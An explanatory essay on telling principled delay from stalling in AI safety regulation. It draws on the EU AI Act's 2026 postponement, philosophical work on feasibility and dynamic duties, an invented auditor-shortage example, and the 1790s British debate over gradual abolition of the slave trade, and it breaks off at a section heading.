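# When Gradual Adoption of AI Safety Regulation Is Principled and When It Is Stalling

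## What does it mean to phase in, postpone or stall an AI safety rule?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which either work in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or serve as a safety part of a regulated product such as a lift. In July 2026, weeks before the first of these duties was due to apply, the EU moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, called the postponement "the bare minimum" in *AI Omnibus* (2026), because the technical standards that companies needed were still missing. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, joined Amnesty International and others in arguing in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amending law "should never have been put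 forward".

Disputes over delay arise because AI safety rules seldom take effect all at once. A government or a company may agree that a rule is necessary but say that it cannot apply yet. Outsiders hear much the same explanation whether the cause is a real limit, such as a test that nobody has developed or an authority that has no staff, or only a wish to put off a duty that has become inconvenient.

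A *principled delay* is required by a real constraint and lasts no longer than necessary, while someone works to remove the constraint. *Stalling* means postponing an accepted obligation when no constraint requires the delay, or without working to remove the constraint. An *accepted obligation* is a duty that a government or company has already enacted, signed or publicly promised, rather than one that others urge it to take on.

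### The forms a delay can take

A *phase-in* is a schedule, set when lawmakers adopt a rule, for applying its parts on different dates. The AI Act had one from the beginning. Its bans on the most harmful practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots) applied from August 2025. The last high-risk rules were due in August 2027. Everyone who voted for the Act could see those dates, so the phase-in did not withdraw anything they had agreed to.

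A *postponement* is a decision to move a date that lawmakers had already set. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the example above, moved the high-risk dates.

In a *grace period*, the rule is in force, but the authorities temporarily suspend penalties or exempt some parties. South Korea's AI Basic Act works this way in 2026. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the Korean science ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year.

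A *trigger* is an event, such as the publication of a standard, that makes a duty start to apply. A *backstop date* is the date on which the duty applies even if that event has not occurred. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first proposed this combination for the high-risk rules in November 2025. Under the proposal, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*, the rules would have applied to the listed uses six months after the Commission found that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and to products after twelve months, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) pointed out that nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would decide. Without a backstop, the duty might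 never have started. Parliament and Council later dropped the trigger and made the two backstop dates fixed start dates.

A *grandfather clause* exempts products already on the market when a rule starts to apply. Under the 2026 regulation, a company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council call this exemption a "grace period", which is confusing because the exemption need not end.

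A *moratorium* bars a government from making or enforcing a kind of rule for a set time. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped the states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* quotes the clause and reports that the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1.

*Repeal and replacement* swaps one duty for another. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support" that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level of it. The same law also contained a delay, but this change is not really one, because the old duty is not coming back.

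The 2026 regulation contains a postponement, a widened grandfather clause, a short grace period for labelling AI-generated content and several replacements. Someone who asks whether "the delay" was reasonable may be asking about any of these, and a good reason for one may not support the others.

### Opposing a rule and delaying one

Some people who welcome a delay never wanted the rule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. She criticizes the 2026 changes as mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time. In the United States, National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) openly argues for a moratorium on state AI rules because many states lack the institutional capacity to write and enforce them, and because early rules could lock in current technology.

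A reader can think these arguments are wrong without calling them stalling, because neither Raposo nor the American writers accepted the duty. They dispute whether it should exist in its present form, and a legislature can settle that dispute by a vote.

The EU institutions are in a different position because they enacted the high-risk duties in 2024. The legislature has already decided that the duties are worth having, so critics of a postponement no longer have to show this, and whoever wants more time must justify it. Delay can therefore be stalling only if the obligation has already been accepted.

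A legislature that accepts a rule can still change it later. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that changing the rules as knowledge improves is a crucial feature of regulating a fast-changing field. A government that no longer supports a rule can repeal it, defend the repeal and take the blame or the credit. Stalling lets a government avoid this, because the rule stays on the books and the lawmakers who wrote it can still point to it, even though nobody has to obey it.

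Who can stall a rule also depends on who committed to it. A company that fought the AI Act must obey it once it applies, but never promised to do what it requires. If that company asks for more time, it is lobbying, and whether stalling follows depends on how the legislature responds. With a voluntary safety commitment, the company made the promise, so the company itself can stall.

In practice, the same organisation often opposes part of a rule and wants to delay the rest. DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's association, openly did both in its February position paper *AI omnibus* (2026), but tried to keep them separate. It argued for delay because the Act was "not yet ready to be implemented", with standards, guidance and national authorities missing. It also opposed parts of the Act, which it said needed "substantive reconsideration". It asked for a separate, quick law to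 move the dates and a slower debate about the content. In a statement from DIGITALEUROPE (2026), its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called for a political conversation about whether the Act as designed would strengthen or constrain Europe's economy.

The EU still put the changes to dates and content into one law, and both camps disliked the result. DIGITALEUROPE feared that the rush to move the dates would leave no time for deeper reform. EDRi and its partners objected that a supposedly technical exercise was being used for substantive deregulation. On either view, when a deadline has to be moved quickly, other changes can be passed along with it.

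### Whether the delay is justified and whether the person asking is sincere

People arguing about delay tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether a constraint requires the delay and whether anyone is working to remove that constraint. The second is whether the person asking for more time wants the rule to apply eventually.

The answers can come apart. Suppose a law will require outside testing of hiring software from next January, and someone asks for another year.

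| | The person asking wants the rule to apply | The person asking hopes it never will |
|---|---|---|
| **The delay is justified** | A minister who campaigned for the law asks for a year because no laboratory has qualified testers yet. The ministry is paying to train them. | A software company that hopes the next parliament will scrap the law points to the same shortage of testers. The shortage is real, and the ministry is training more. |
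| **The delay is not justified** | An official who believes in the law has heard that testers are scarce. In fact three qualified laboratories have free places. | A company whose software has already passed such a test says that it cannot be ready, and spends the year lobbying for repeal. |

The earlier definition of stalling does not depend on motive. If the official in the table gets the extra year, the government is stalling, even if the official believes in the law. A necessary delay is not stalling just because the company asking for it hopes for repeal. This helps outsiders, because they cannot know the company's motives but can ask the laboratories whether the delay is necessary.

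Motive still counts as evidence, because someone who wants a rule gone has a reason to exaggerate the obstacle and little reason to help remove it. A delay that starts out justified can therefore turn into stalling if the testers never get their training and nobody asks why.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, takes a position close to that of the minister in the table. Duball reports in *Navigate 2025* that McNamara called the AI Act "a welcomed attempt to govern in this area" and thought a delay acceptable because companies needed to know what they had to comply with. One worry was that the code of practice for general-purpose models, due on 2 May 2025, was still unfinished, while the duties it explained were to apply on 2 August. McNamara also warned that a long delay would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed. DIGITALEUROPE notes that the duties for general-purpose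 models did apply from that August, supported by a code. A request for delay can therefore be sincere, and reasonable given what people know at the time, but still turn out to be unnecessary.

### Why some people favour gradual adoption and others distrust it

The simplest argument for going slowly is cost. DIGITALEUROPE's May 2026 press release, *AI omnibus*, put the first-year cost of certifying machinery under two overlapping laws at up to €600,000 for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer. This industry figure is an upper limit, and it reflects the overlap between the laws more than the speed of their adoption. But time does affect cost, because a company that learns the requirements late may have to rework a product it already sells instead of building them into its next one.

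The second argument for postponement concerns standards. The AI Act lays down general requirements, and a *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that turns them into concrete steps. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching rule. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that complies in its own way risks an authority disagreeing with its reading of the rule. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the new dates are meant to help ensure that standards and other support tools are in place before the high-risk rules start.

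Lawmakers are also uncertain about AI itself, and those who act early may guard against the wrong thing. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. They still recommend making rules, which lawmakers should expect to revise, over waiting. They compare waiting for full knowledge to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and they insist that not acting is itself a decision.

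Competition comes up most often in political speeches. The National Law Review article warns that a country with burdensome rules may lose its technological lead to rivals with fewer constraints. When the EU's member states approved the 2026 changes, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called them a step towards "a more competitive European Union", as reported in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the other three arguments, competition does not by itself give a date when the delay should end, because foreign rivals will still be there after standards are published and knowledge improves.

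People who distrust delay focus first on those the rule would have protected. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, explains that under the new dates, companies do not have to show until December 2027 that the AI they use to pick job applicants, score borrowers or price insurance is safe. The requirements for AI in medical devices and toys do not apply until August 2028. A better standard two years later does not help someone whom a faulty system denies a loan in the meantime.

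Critics also worry about lobbying, because companies that lose the argument over a law can try again before it applies, when public attention has moved on. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* warned that powerful actors could treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". Concessions may not end the pressure either. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's wider drive to cut regulation too slow, too costly and too complicated. A critic can read those complaints as proof that industry will always ask for more, while the companies would answer that the burden on them has hardly shrunk.

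Critics also fear that one extension will lead to another. The EU moved its dates because standards and national authorities were late, and the same argument could be made if they are late again in 2027. The European Parliament and Council evidently saw this risk, since they called on the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". CCIA Europe welcomed the postponement, but in the same statement it regretted that negotiators had refused a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, where the official guidance was also late.

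The two camps disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. EDRi and its partners do not claim that the standards were ready. They say the EU should have kept the dates and responded with timely guidance, properly funded authorities and usable compliance tools. Industry replies that companies cannot rely on help that has not yet arrived.

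## When does infeasibility excuse not acting yet?

Companies that say they cannot comply until help arrives are relying on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can." But "can" is vague, and people who want to put off a duty have a reason to leave it vague.

Suppose a law requires each of a country's 15 AI developers to undergo an outside safety audit every year. Each audit takes four auditors six months, and the country has only ten auditors. The government supports the law but says it cannot apply yet. Ten auditors cannot complete 15 such audits in a year, but it doesn't follow that the government may leave all 15 developers unaudited.

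### Ideal and nonideal theory

The philosopher John Rawls divided the theory of justice into *ideal theory* and *nonideal theory*. Valentini explains in *The Case for Ideal Theory* that ideal theory assumes that everyone does what they ought to do and that conditions are good enough to meet people's basic rights and needs. Nonideal theory covers situations in which people do not comply or conditions are too poor, as in a country that has a good audit law but too few auditors.

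Simmons (2010) complained in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* that philosophers constantly used this distinction but seldom examined it. In *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, Hendrix (2010) sets out Simmons's reading of Rawls, in which some obstacles to justice, such as severe poverty, hold back even people who want to do the right thing. Others come from people who know what justice requires and choose not to do it. Hendrix thinks real societies usually have both at once. The auditors, too, may be scarce both because auditing AI is a new profession and because the finance ministry refused to pay for training.

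On Simmons's reading, a step towards justice has to meet three conditions. It must be morally permissible, meaning it does not damage anyone's legitimate interests too deeply. It must be politically possible, with some hope of being put into practice. And it must be likely to move society in the right direction. Simmons also takes from Rawls the rule that reformers should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones.

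Simmons judges a reform's possibility and success by the whole route to a just society. By that standard, a reform that improves things this year can be unacceptable because it blocks a larger improvement later, and one that looks worse this year can be acceptable if it keeps that improvement possible. Suppose the government lets developers audit themselves until there are enough outside auditors. That may be better than no audits, and it would be easy to enact. But if developers get used to it and nobody trains the outside auditors, the country may never get the outside audits it voted for.

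Some philosophers doubt that a distant ideal is much use as a guide. Hendrix suggests starting with injustices that people already know how to fight, because the power relations that obstruct justice can also distort our picture of the ideal. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, argues that aiming at an ideal does not reliably lead reformers to the best state of affairs they could reach. These doubts have less force against an accepted obligation. The audit law's goal of 15 audits a year is far more modest than a perfectly just society, and anyone can check whether a step leads towards that goal.

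### What "feasible" means

Simmons's conditions leave open how likely success has to be, and for whom. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood defined feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying" (quoted in Stemplowska 2016, *Feasibility*). They used two cases to show why possibility or probability alone is the wrong test. Someone with no medical training could *possibly* perform brain surgery by making all the right movements through luck, but nobody would call the operation feasible, because the attempt would almost certainly fail. A parent who likes to stay in bed at weekends will *probably* miss a daughter's hockey games, yet going is feasible because the parent would almost certainly get there after trying.

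Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), replaced this single definition with two tests. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, gives their exact wording. Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome in a given context only if doing so conflicts with no hard constraint. The scalar test compares outcomes by their chances. Outcome O₁ is more feasible for agent X than outcome O₂ is for agent Y when, given the soft constraints,

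P(O₁, if X tries) > P(O₂, if Y tries).

A *hard constraint* is a limit that no effort can remove, such as a law of logic or physics. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, gives the example of strikers who demand that every worker in the country earn more than the average wage. A law that required every AI model to be safer than the average model would be just as impossible to meet, however long it was postponed. *Soft constraints* are economic, political or cultural conditions that make success less likely but can change over time. The EU's reason for moving its dates was that technical standards were late, which is a soft constraint because people can put more or less effort into writing standards.

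Brennan and Southwood's definition needs a cut-off for what counts as a "reasonable" chance of success. Stemplowska assumes at least 50 percent, mainly for convenience. Gilabert objects to any fixed cut-off because it hides differences between options on the same side of the line, and because someone can have a duty to try even when the odds are very poor. In his example, a psychopath will kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on the first try. The man will probably fail, but he still has a duty to pick a card.

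Without a cut-off, however, the binary test excludes very little. Lawford-Smith (2012) accepts this in *Understanding Political Feasibility*. She thinks a purely binary notion is nearly useless in politics and that feasibility is more useful for ranking options. So someone who calls an AI rule "infeasible" usually means that it would be difficult or expensive, or that it could not happen by a certain date.

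Whether an action is feasible depends heavily on the date. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, repeats Lawford-Smith's example of a person who knows no Portuguese and so cannot speak it today, but can take lessons and speak it later. The government in the invented case is in the same position. With ten auditors, it cannot complete 15 audits this year, but in three years that many may be routine.

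### "Can't" and "won't"

Suppose nothing would persuade a lecturer to dance like a chicken in front of her students. She is able to do it, even though the chance that she will is close to zero. Stemplowska takes this case from the philosopher David Estlund, who used such examples to argue that a lack of motivation does not cancel a duty. Estlund says that some people are so selfish that they cannot bring themselves to stop littering, but they still ought to stop.

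Gilabert agrees with Estlund about the litterers but thinks Estlund describes them wrongly. In Gilabert's view, they are unwilling to stop littering, or would find it hard, but they are able to. A person with a severe phobia is a better example of someone who cannot will an action, and Estlund allows that a phobia might cancel a duty. The dispute matters for psychology but has little bearing on a software company, because a company cannot have a phobia and both philosophers would deny that reluctance excuses it from acting.

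Telling reluctance from inability is harder in practice. Stemplowska proposes that a person is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to act. By this test, a woman who normally cannot make herself approach a spider is able to if she would do it when her child's happiness depended on it. Someone about to collapse from exhaustion, however, may be unable to stay awake for any reward.

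This test relies on a distinction that Stemplowska borrows from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, between what is difficult and what is costly. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult, though you may not mind doing it. Kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it is disgusting. Only difficulty makes an action less feasible. If a developer says that it cannot have its records ready for the auditors by January, an outsider can ask whether it would meet the deadline if a large government contract depended on doing so. If it would, the developer is complaining about cost. The cost may be a good reason to change the rule, but the developer should state it so that others can weigh it against the benefit of the audit.

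The incentive test can show that someone was able to act, if an incentive works, but it can't show that they were unable to. As Guillery points out in *The Concept of Feasibility*, a stubborn person might resist every incentive and still be able to act without any trouble. Stemplowska is also sceptical of asking whether someone tried in good faith, because people deceive themselves about how hard they are trying and might have done more, whatever sacrifices they can point to.

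Another excuse, predicting one's own failure, mixes "can't" with "won't." Gilabert imagines Celeste, a gifted party leader who could do more for justice than her successor but expects, after many years in power, to become corrupt. He is torn about whether she should step down, because it seems evasive for her to treat her own future conduct as a fact of nature but irresponsible to ignore it. Even if she ought to leave, he says, she should also strengthen her resolve and work to change the party rules that make corruption tempting. Similarly, a regulator that expects to bungle its first audits may have a reason to start with a few developers, but it also has to fix whatever would make the audits go wrong.

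### When the missing votes belong to other people

Suppose the minister in charge of audits wants to train more auditors and the officials are willing, but parliament refuses to pay. The minister and officials cannot spend money that parliament has not granted.

As Silva explains Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's account, other people's motivation is a soft constraint on what an agent can do, but the agent's own motivation is not. Parliament's refusal is therefore a real obstacle for the minister, but not for the members who refuse. Silva gives the example of a US senator voting on a fair healthcare bill. The senator can make the bill more likely to pass simply by voting for it. Doing so might end the senator's career, but that makes the vote risky, not infeasible.

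So whether "there is no majority for this" works as an excuse depends on who says it. The minister can use it, at least while trying to win the votes, but a party that withholds its votes cannot, because it would be citing its own decision. Parliament as a whole cannot use it either. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent if it has a procedure for deciding together and coordinating its members, and a parliament has one.

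Two parties might each be willing to vote for the money only if the other did. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's with this structure. A patient will die unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch then stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Each doctor intends to play golf whatever the other does. Slice is right not to cut because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch because Slice won't operate. The patient dies, and it is hard to say which doctor did wrong.

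Stemplowska's answer depends on what the doctors know. If they cannot communicate, and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent, saving the patient is not feasible for them and neither has failed in a duty. If Slice had a way of bringing Patch to the hospital, Slice should have used it. Political parties can nearly always talk to each other, so when two parties each blame the other's refusal, their excuse is weak until they have tried to find out whether they can agree.

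A lack of votes is an even weaker excuse for delay once a rule is law, because an enacted rule applies on its date unless somebody changes it. Parliament has to vote for a postponement, so the government cannot explain one by a lack of votes, though it may fairly blame parliament for the shortage of auditors.

### Dynamic duties

Guillery describes a party that wants a more participatory form of democracy but has few seats. The party may have no duty to spend time on a bill that cannot pass given the current parliament and public opinion, but it may still have a duty to change public opinion.

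Gilabert calls a duty of this second kind a *dynamic duty*. It is a duty to change present circumstances so that somebody can achieve something later, or more easily, whereas an ordinary duty is to achieve it in circumstances as they are. For example, workers first campaigned for the right to vote, and then used their votes to press for minimum pay, limits on working hours and safer workplaces.

If a hard constraint makes an action impossible, the duty to perform it disappears. An agent facing a soft constraint may have good reason not to attempt the action yet, but acquires a duty to build the capacity for it. Gilabert also applies this to ignorance, so a government that does not know how to test a model for some danger should be paying someone to find out.

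Building capacity can mean accepting a worse result for a while. In Gilabert's scheme, a society at P wants to reach R but cannot get there directly. It can move to S or to Q. S is better than Q, but only Q leads on to R, so someone who compared only the next steps would choose S and never reach the goal. This is close to Simmons's point about judging a step by the whole route, but Gilabert also warns that Q may violate some people's rights for the benefit of others, carry a serious risk of disaster, or perpetuate itself so that the society never moves on to R.

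When a reform lacks votes, delaying its start can be a way to build the capacity to pass it. Silva discusses "sunrise" laws, which take effect many years after lawmakers pass them. People who would fight a reform that starts now may accept one that starts later. Silva adds that such laws work best where they are hard to repeal. An amendment to the US Constitution would probably survive until its starting date, while a bare majority in the British House of Commons can undo almost anything. The AI Act's high-risk rules also had distant starting dates, and the EU moved them with an ordinary law.

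### How much the shortage of auditors excuses

An audit that takes four people six months uses two person-years of work, so ten auditors have enough time for five audits a year. Fifteen audits would take 30 auditors. The shortage therefore excuses postponing ten of the fifteen audits this year, but not the other five.

The figure of five audits a year assumes some flexibility in team size. Ten auditors make two teams of four, each of which can complete two audits a year, with two people left over. Those two can complete a fifth audit if they may spend the whole year on it. If the law requires teams of four, the country can complete only four audits a year until somebody changes that requirement.

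Hamlin points out that actions can each be feasible alone but not together. Here, the auditors could inspect any one of the 15 developers but not all of them, so no single developer can show that its own audit is impossible. The government has to choose, and Simmons's rule of priority suggests starting with the developers whose systems could do the most harm.

The government also has a dynamic duty to train 20 more auditors. Suppose two experienced auditors can teach ten trainees a year, and only ten suitable people apply each year. The two auditors cannot carry out audits while they are teaching.

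| Year | Auditors | Teaching | Carrying out audits | Audits completed | Audits excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

If some of the country's ten auditors train new ones instead of auditing, the country completes four audits in the first year rather than five, but 28 over three years rather than 15. In Gilabert's terms, five audits a year without training is S, four audits with training is Q, and full compliance is R. His warning about rights applies here because the burden of the missing audit falls on the people who use the fifth developer's system.

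A government might instead train auditors on this schedule but suspend every audit until the third year. It would then skip 30 audits. The shortage of auditors would excuse 17 of them, but the government would need another reason for skipping the other 13. If it suspended the audits and trained nobody, it would still have ten auditors when the suspension ended, and could make the same excuse again.

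### Objections to these accounts of feasibility

Guillery argues that "feasible" has no single meaning for these tests to capture. Whether something is feasible depends on which facts one treats as fixed, and speakers often do not say which. The right reply to a claim of infeasibility is to ask what the speaker is holding fixed. If the minister holds fixed the number of auditors and the length of an audit, five audits are feasible. If the number of auditors can grow, 15 are feasible by the third year. If foreign auditors may enter the country, all 15 might be feasible at once.

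This question is worth asking anyone who wants more time, but Guillery deliberately offers no general rule for deciding which facts to hold fixed. For accepted obligations, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's treatment of motivation suggests part of an answer. If an agent's own unwillingness does not count as a constraint, then a government should not hold fixed anything it could change by deciding to, such as its own training budget.

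Wiens criticizes the division between hard and soft constraints. He quotes Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, who said that a continental free trade regime could not feasibly start in 2017 because conditions in Africa would not be ready. Jonathan did not mean that starting then would break a law of logic or physics. Wiens adds that money, institutions and political will also have hard limits. He proposes treating them all as one stock of resources, which people can convert or invest, and calling an outcome feasible only if people could reach it with the stock they have or could build up.

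Silva answers that a financial limit no effort could shift was always a hard constraint, but that not every shortage of money is one. In Silva's view, the United States has the resources for a fairer healthcare system, and the obstacle is political opposition, which persuasion and bargaining can reduce. That seems enough to defend the distinction. But Wiens is right that building capacity uses up resources, as happens when the two auditors leave their audits to teach. A government that cites a shortage should therefore be ready to say what it gave up to reduce it.

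Wiens also thinks it is a confusion to say that something infeasible now may become feasible later. If people can reach it by a long series of steps, he says, it was feasible all along. Silva offers same-sex marriage in the United States as a counterexample. Support rose from 12.6 percent in 1988 to 54.9 percent in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, and Silva finds it odd to say that legalisation was already highly feasible in the 1980s. Gilabert regards the disagreement as one of terminology. For the audit law he is right, because the government should start training people now whichever description we use.

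The last objection is that nobody can predict the results of such long projects. Silva concedes this for plans that span centuries but not for those that take a few decades. Delays to AI rules usually last a year or several, so the speed at which AI changes makes prediction harder than the length of the delay does. If the number of developers doubles to 30 while the government is training auditors for 15, the government will need 60 auditors in the third year but have only 30. It would then have a new and genuine excuse for not doing half of the audits, unless it could have foreseen the growth and trained more people.

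## What did gradual reform mean in the fights over slavery and school segregation?

In the invented audit case, the government could shorten the delay by training more auditors. The obstacles were harder to remove when the British Parliament debated the Atlantic slave trade, until it banned British participation in 1807, and when Americans fought over segregated schools, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1954. Many who asked for more time had accepted reform in principle, but the people who could remove the obstacles often wanted to keep them.

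### How the Commons voted for "gradual" abolition

In April 1791, William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in the House of Commons, moved to end the slave trade and lost by 163 votes to 88. The public then sent Parliament more than 500 petitions, and he tried again on 2 April 1792. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, said he too wanted the trade to end, but not immediately. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition*, a printed report of the speeches, records him offering "a moderate and a middle way of proceeding" that would spare West Indian property.

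Dundas proposed adding the word "gradually" to Wilberforce's motion. The Commons agreed by 193 votes to 125, then passed the amended motion by 230 to 85, its first vote for abolition in any form.

The planters said they needed new captives because more enslaved people died on the islands than were born there. Dundas wanted to use the interval to raise the birth rate, educate children and end hereditary slavery. He expected that the planters would then learn from experience that their fears were groundless. He recalled that Scottish mine owners had predicted ruin if Parliament freed their bound colliers, and that within a year of the change the fear had "vanished in smoke".

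Robert Jenkinson, a future prime minister, thought the slave trade would soon end by itself. He said that deaths on the islands had exceeded births by two and a half per cent between 1730 and 1755, but by only one per cent between 1768 and 1788. The price of captives had nearly doubled in twenty years, so planters would come to prefer raising children to buying adults. He argued that an immediate ban would only lead to smuggling.

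William Pitt, the prime minister and Dundas's close friend, took Wilberforce's side. He promised to support gradual abolition if anyone could show that it would end the trade sooner or more surely than a ban, but he did not believe it would. He argued that if captives were already too expensive, smuggled ones would cost even more. The islands had too few women because the ships brought mostly men, and the newly landed died in the greatest numbers. Continuing the trade would therefore preserve the conditions its defenders gave as reasons for continuing it, and Pitt compared them to someone who waits for a river to run dry before crossing.

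Edmund Burke, the politician and philosopher, wrote the most developed gradualist plan, his *Sketch of a Negro Code*. He drafted it around 1780 and sent it to Dundas a week after the vote. It would have required slave ships to be licensed and inspected. In the colonies, it would have appointed an official protector of enslaved people, safeguarded their marriages and let some buy their freedom. Burke thought the trade existed because plantations demanded labour, so he wanted Parliament to reform slavery and the trade together. He feared that if Parliament banned only the trade, the trade would continue illegally and without any rules.

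Burke's plan was stronger than a plea to wait because it gave named officials work to do from the first day. But it would have depended on enforcement in societies run by slaveholders. One speaker in the 1792 debate pointed out that colonial laws already limited whippings, but the courts refused to hear enslaved witnesses, so an owner could break the law in front of a hundred of them without risk of conviction.

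On 23 April Dundas presented a timetable under which British ships would stop supplying slaves to foreign colonies in May 1793 and stop trading in slaves altogether on 1 January 1800. Until then, they could carry no more males than females, and no male over 20 or female over 16. The opposition leader, Charles James Fox, was disgusted that Dundas would encourage traders to take women and children so that planters could breed more slaves.

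The abolitionists tried to bring the end date forward. The Commons rejected 1793 by 158 votes to 109 and 1795 by 161 to 121, but chose 1 January 1796 by 151 to 132. Dundas then withdrew and left the abolitionists to write the bill.

The resolutions then went to the House of Lords, which voted 63 to 36 to hold its own inquiry. The peers heard witnesses for six days, ended the session without a decision and abandoned the inquiry in 1794. The Commons had publicly promised that the slave trade would end in 1796, but no law required it.

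### What Dundas did when 1796 came

Britain and France went to war in February 1793. A year later Wilberforce proposed a smaller bill, which would only have stopped British ships from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies. Ending that trade had been the first step in Dundas's own timetable. Yet Dundas told Wilberforce in a letter that he had used "all the influence I possess" to keep the subject out of Parliament, at least during the war (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). The bill passed the Commons, but the Lords postponed it.

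In February 1795 Wilberforce asked the Commons to carry out its own decision. Dundas replied that 1796 was too early, because planters needed time to import enough people to sustain the population in future. The Commons adjourned the question by 78 votes to 61.

Wilberforce introduced another bill to abolish the slave trade in 1796, and it survived its early votes. On 15 March, before the final vote, Dundas acknowledged that the trade was unjust but said that this was not the "proper time" to abolish it, and that abolition needed the planters' cooperation. The bill failed by 74 votes to 70. There is no record that Dundas voted. A week later, the Society of West India Planters and Merchants thanked him for his "effectual opposition".

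In 1797 Dundas supported a motion by Charles Ellis, an MP who owned a plantation in Jamaica. The motion invited the colonial assemblies to improve the treatment of enslaved people, supposedly as a step towards ending the trade. By October 1804 only Barbados had attempted even token legislation. Jamaica's assembly had answered that it could never give up its right to labourers from Africa.

Dundas's own end date, 1 January 1800, passed without a ban. Wilberforce tried that winter to win Dundas's support for one, though he expected him to refuse. Four years later, a speaker reminded the Commons that its resolutions of 1792 "had not been followed up", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

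Parliament finally abolished the slave trade in 1807, under a new prime minister, Lord Grenville, who introduced the bill in the Lords first. The Lords approved it by 100 votes to 36 and the Commons by 283 to 16.

### Was Dundas responsible for the delay?

Mullen calls Dundas a "great delayer" of abolition. British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery after 1793. In 2021, Edinburgh approved a plaque for Dundas's monument that attributes the enslavement of more than half a million Africans to his actions. Another historian, McCarthy (2022), considers that attribution a falsification. She argues in *Bad History* that the House of Lords, King George III, the war and fear of revolution would have prevented abolition in the 1790s whatever Dundas did.

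They disagree less about 1792 than their titles suggest. Mullen concedes that immediate abolition would probably have failed that year, and Wilberforce saw no chance of getting it through the Lords. Stephen Fuller, the Jamaican planters' agent in London, thought the word "gradual" made the motion more dangerous to the colonies, because without it the Commons would have rejected abolition. Mullen also accepts that the amendment set an important precedent.

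The vote of March 1796 is better evidence against Dundas, because it would have been a tie if two members had changed sides. Mullen counts twelve Scottish allies of Dundas among the MPs who opposed the abolition bill, and believes that Dundas's speech persuaded others. McCarthy replies that 31 Scottish members did not vote, which would be odd if Dundas controlled them. MPs were free to vote as they liked on abolition, and many others spoke against the bill. Wilberforce blamed his own supporters, ten or twelve of whom were in the country or at the opera.

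Dundas may well have decided the vote in the Commons that day. But the bill would still have needed the approval of the Lords, who had already blocked abolition in 1792 and part of it in 1794. Mullen's own estimate, that Dundas delayed abolition from about 1796 to 1805, assumes that the Lords would have agreed to it. McCarthy is therefore right that Dundas alone can't be blamed for the whole delay.

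Dundas could have been stalling, postponing a duty without good reason, even if others would have blocked abolition anyway. He said that abolition required the planters' cooperation, but he knew by 1794 that this cooperation was not coming, since he was telling Wilberforce that the colonies would not submit "unless compelled". He did little to compel them, though Mullen notes that the same government overrode colonial objections when it wanted enslaved soldiers. It bought about 13,400 people for its West India regiments between 1795 and 1808.

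McCarthy's best argument for Dundas is that his plan closely resembled a Danish edict of March 1792, which banned the slave trade from 1803 (*Historians, Activists and Britain's Slave Trade Abolition Debate*, 2022). In *Henry Dundas and Abolition of the British Slave Trade* (2023), she adds archival evidence that he sincerely sought gradual abolition, beginning with an immediate end to trade with foreign colonies.

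That may be true of April 1792. But in 1794 he tried to keep Parliament from discussing this step, and in 1800 he let his own deadline pass. The war explains some of his caution, but not why he kept insisting on the consent of assemblies that had refused it. His conduct after 1792 fits the definition of stalling, even if he meant what he said at first.

### Heyrick's case against gradualism

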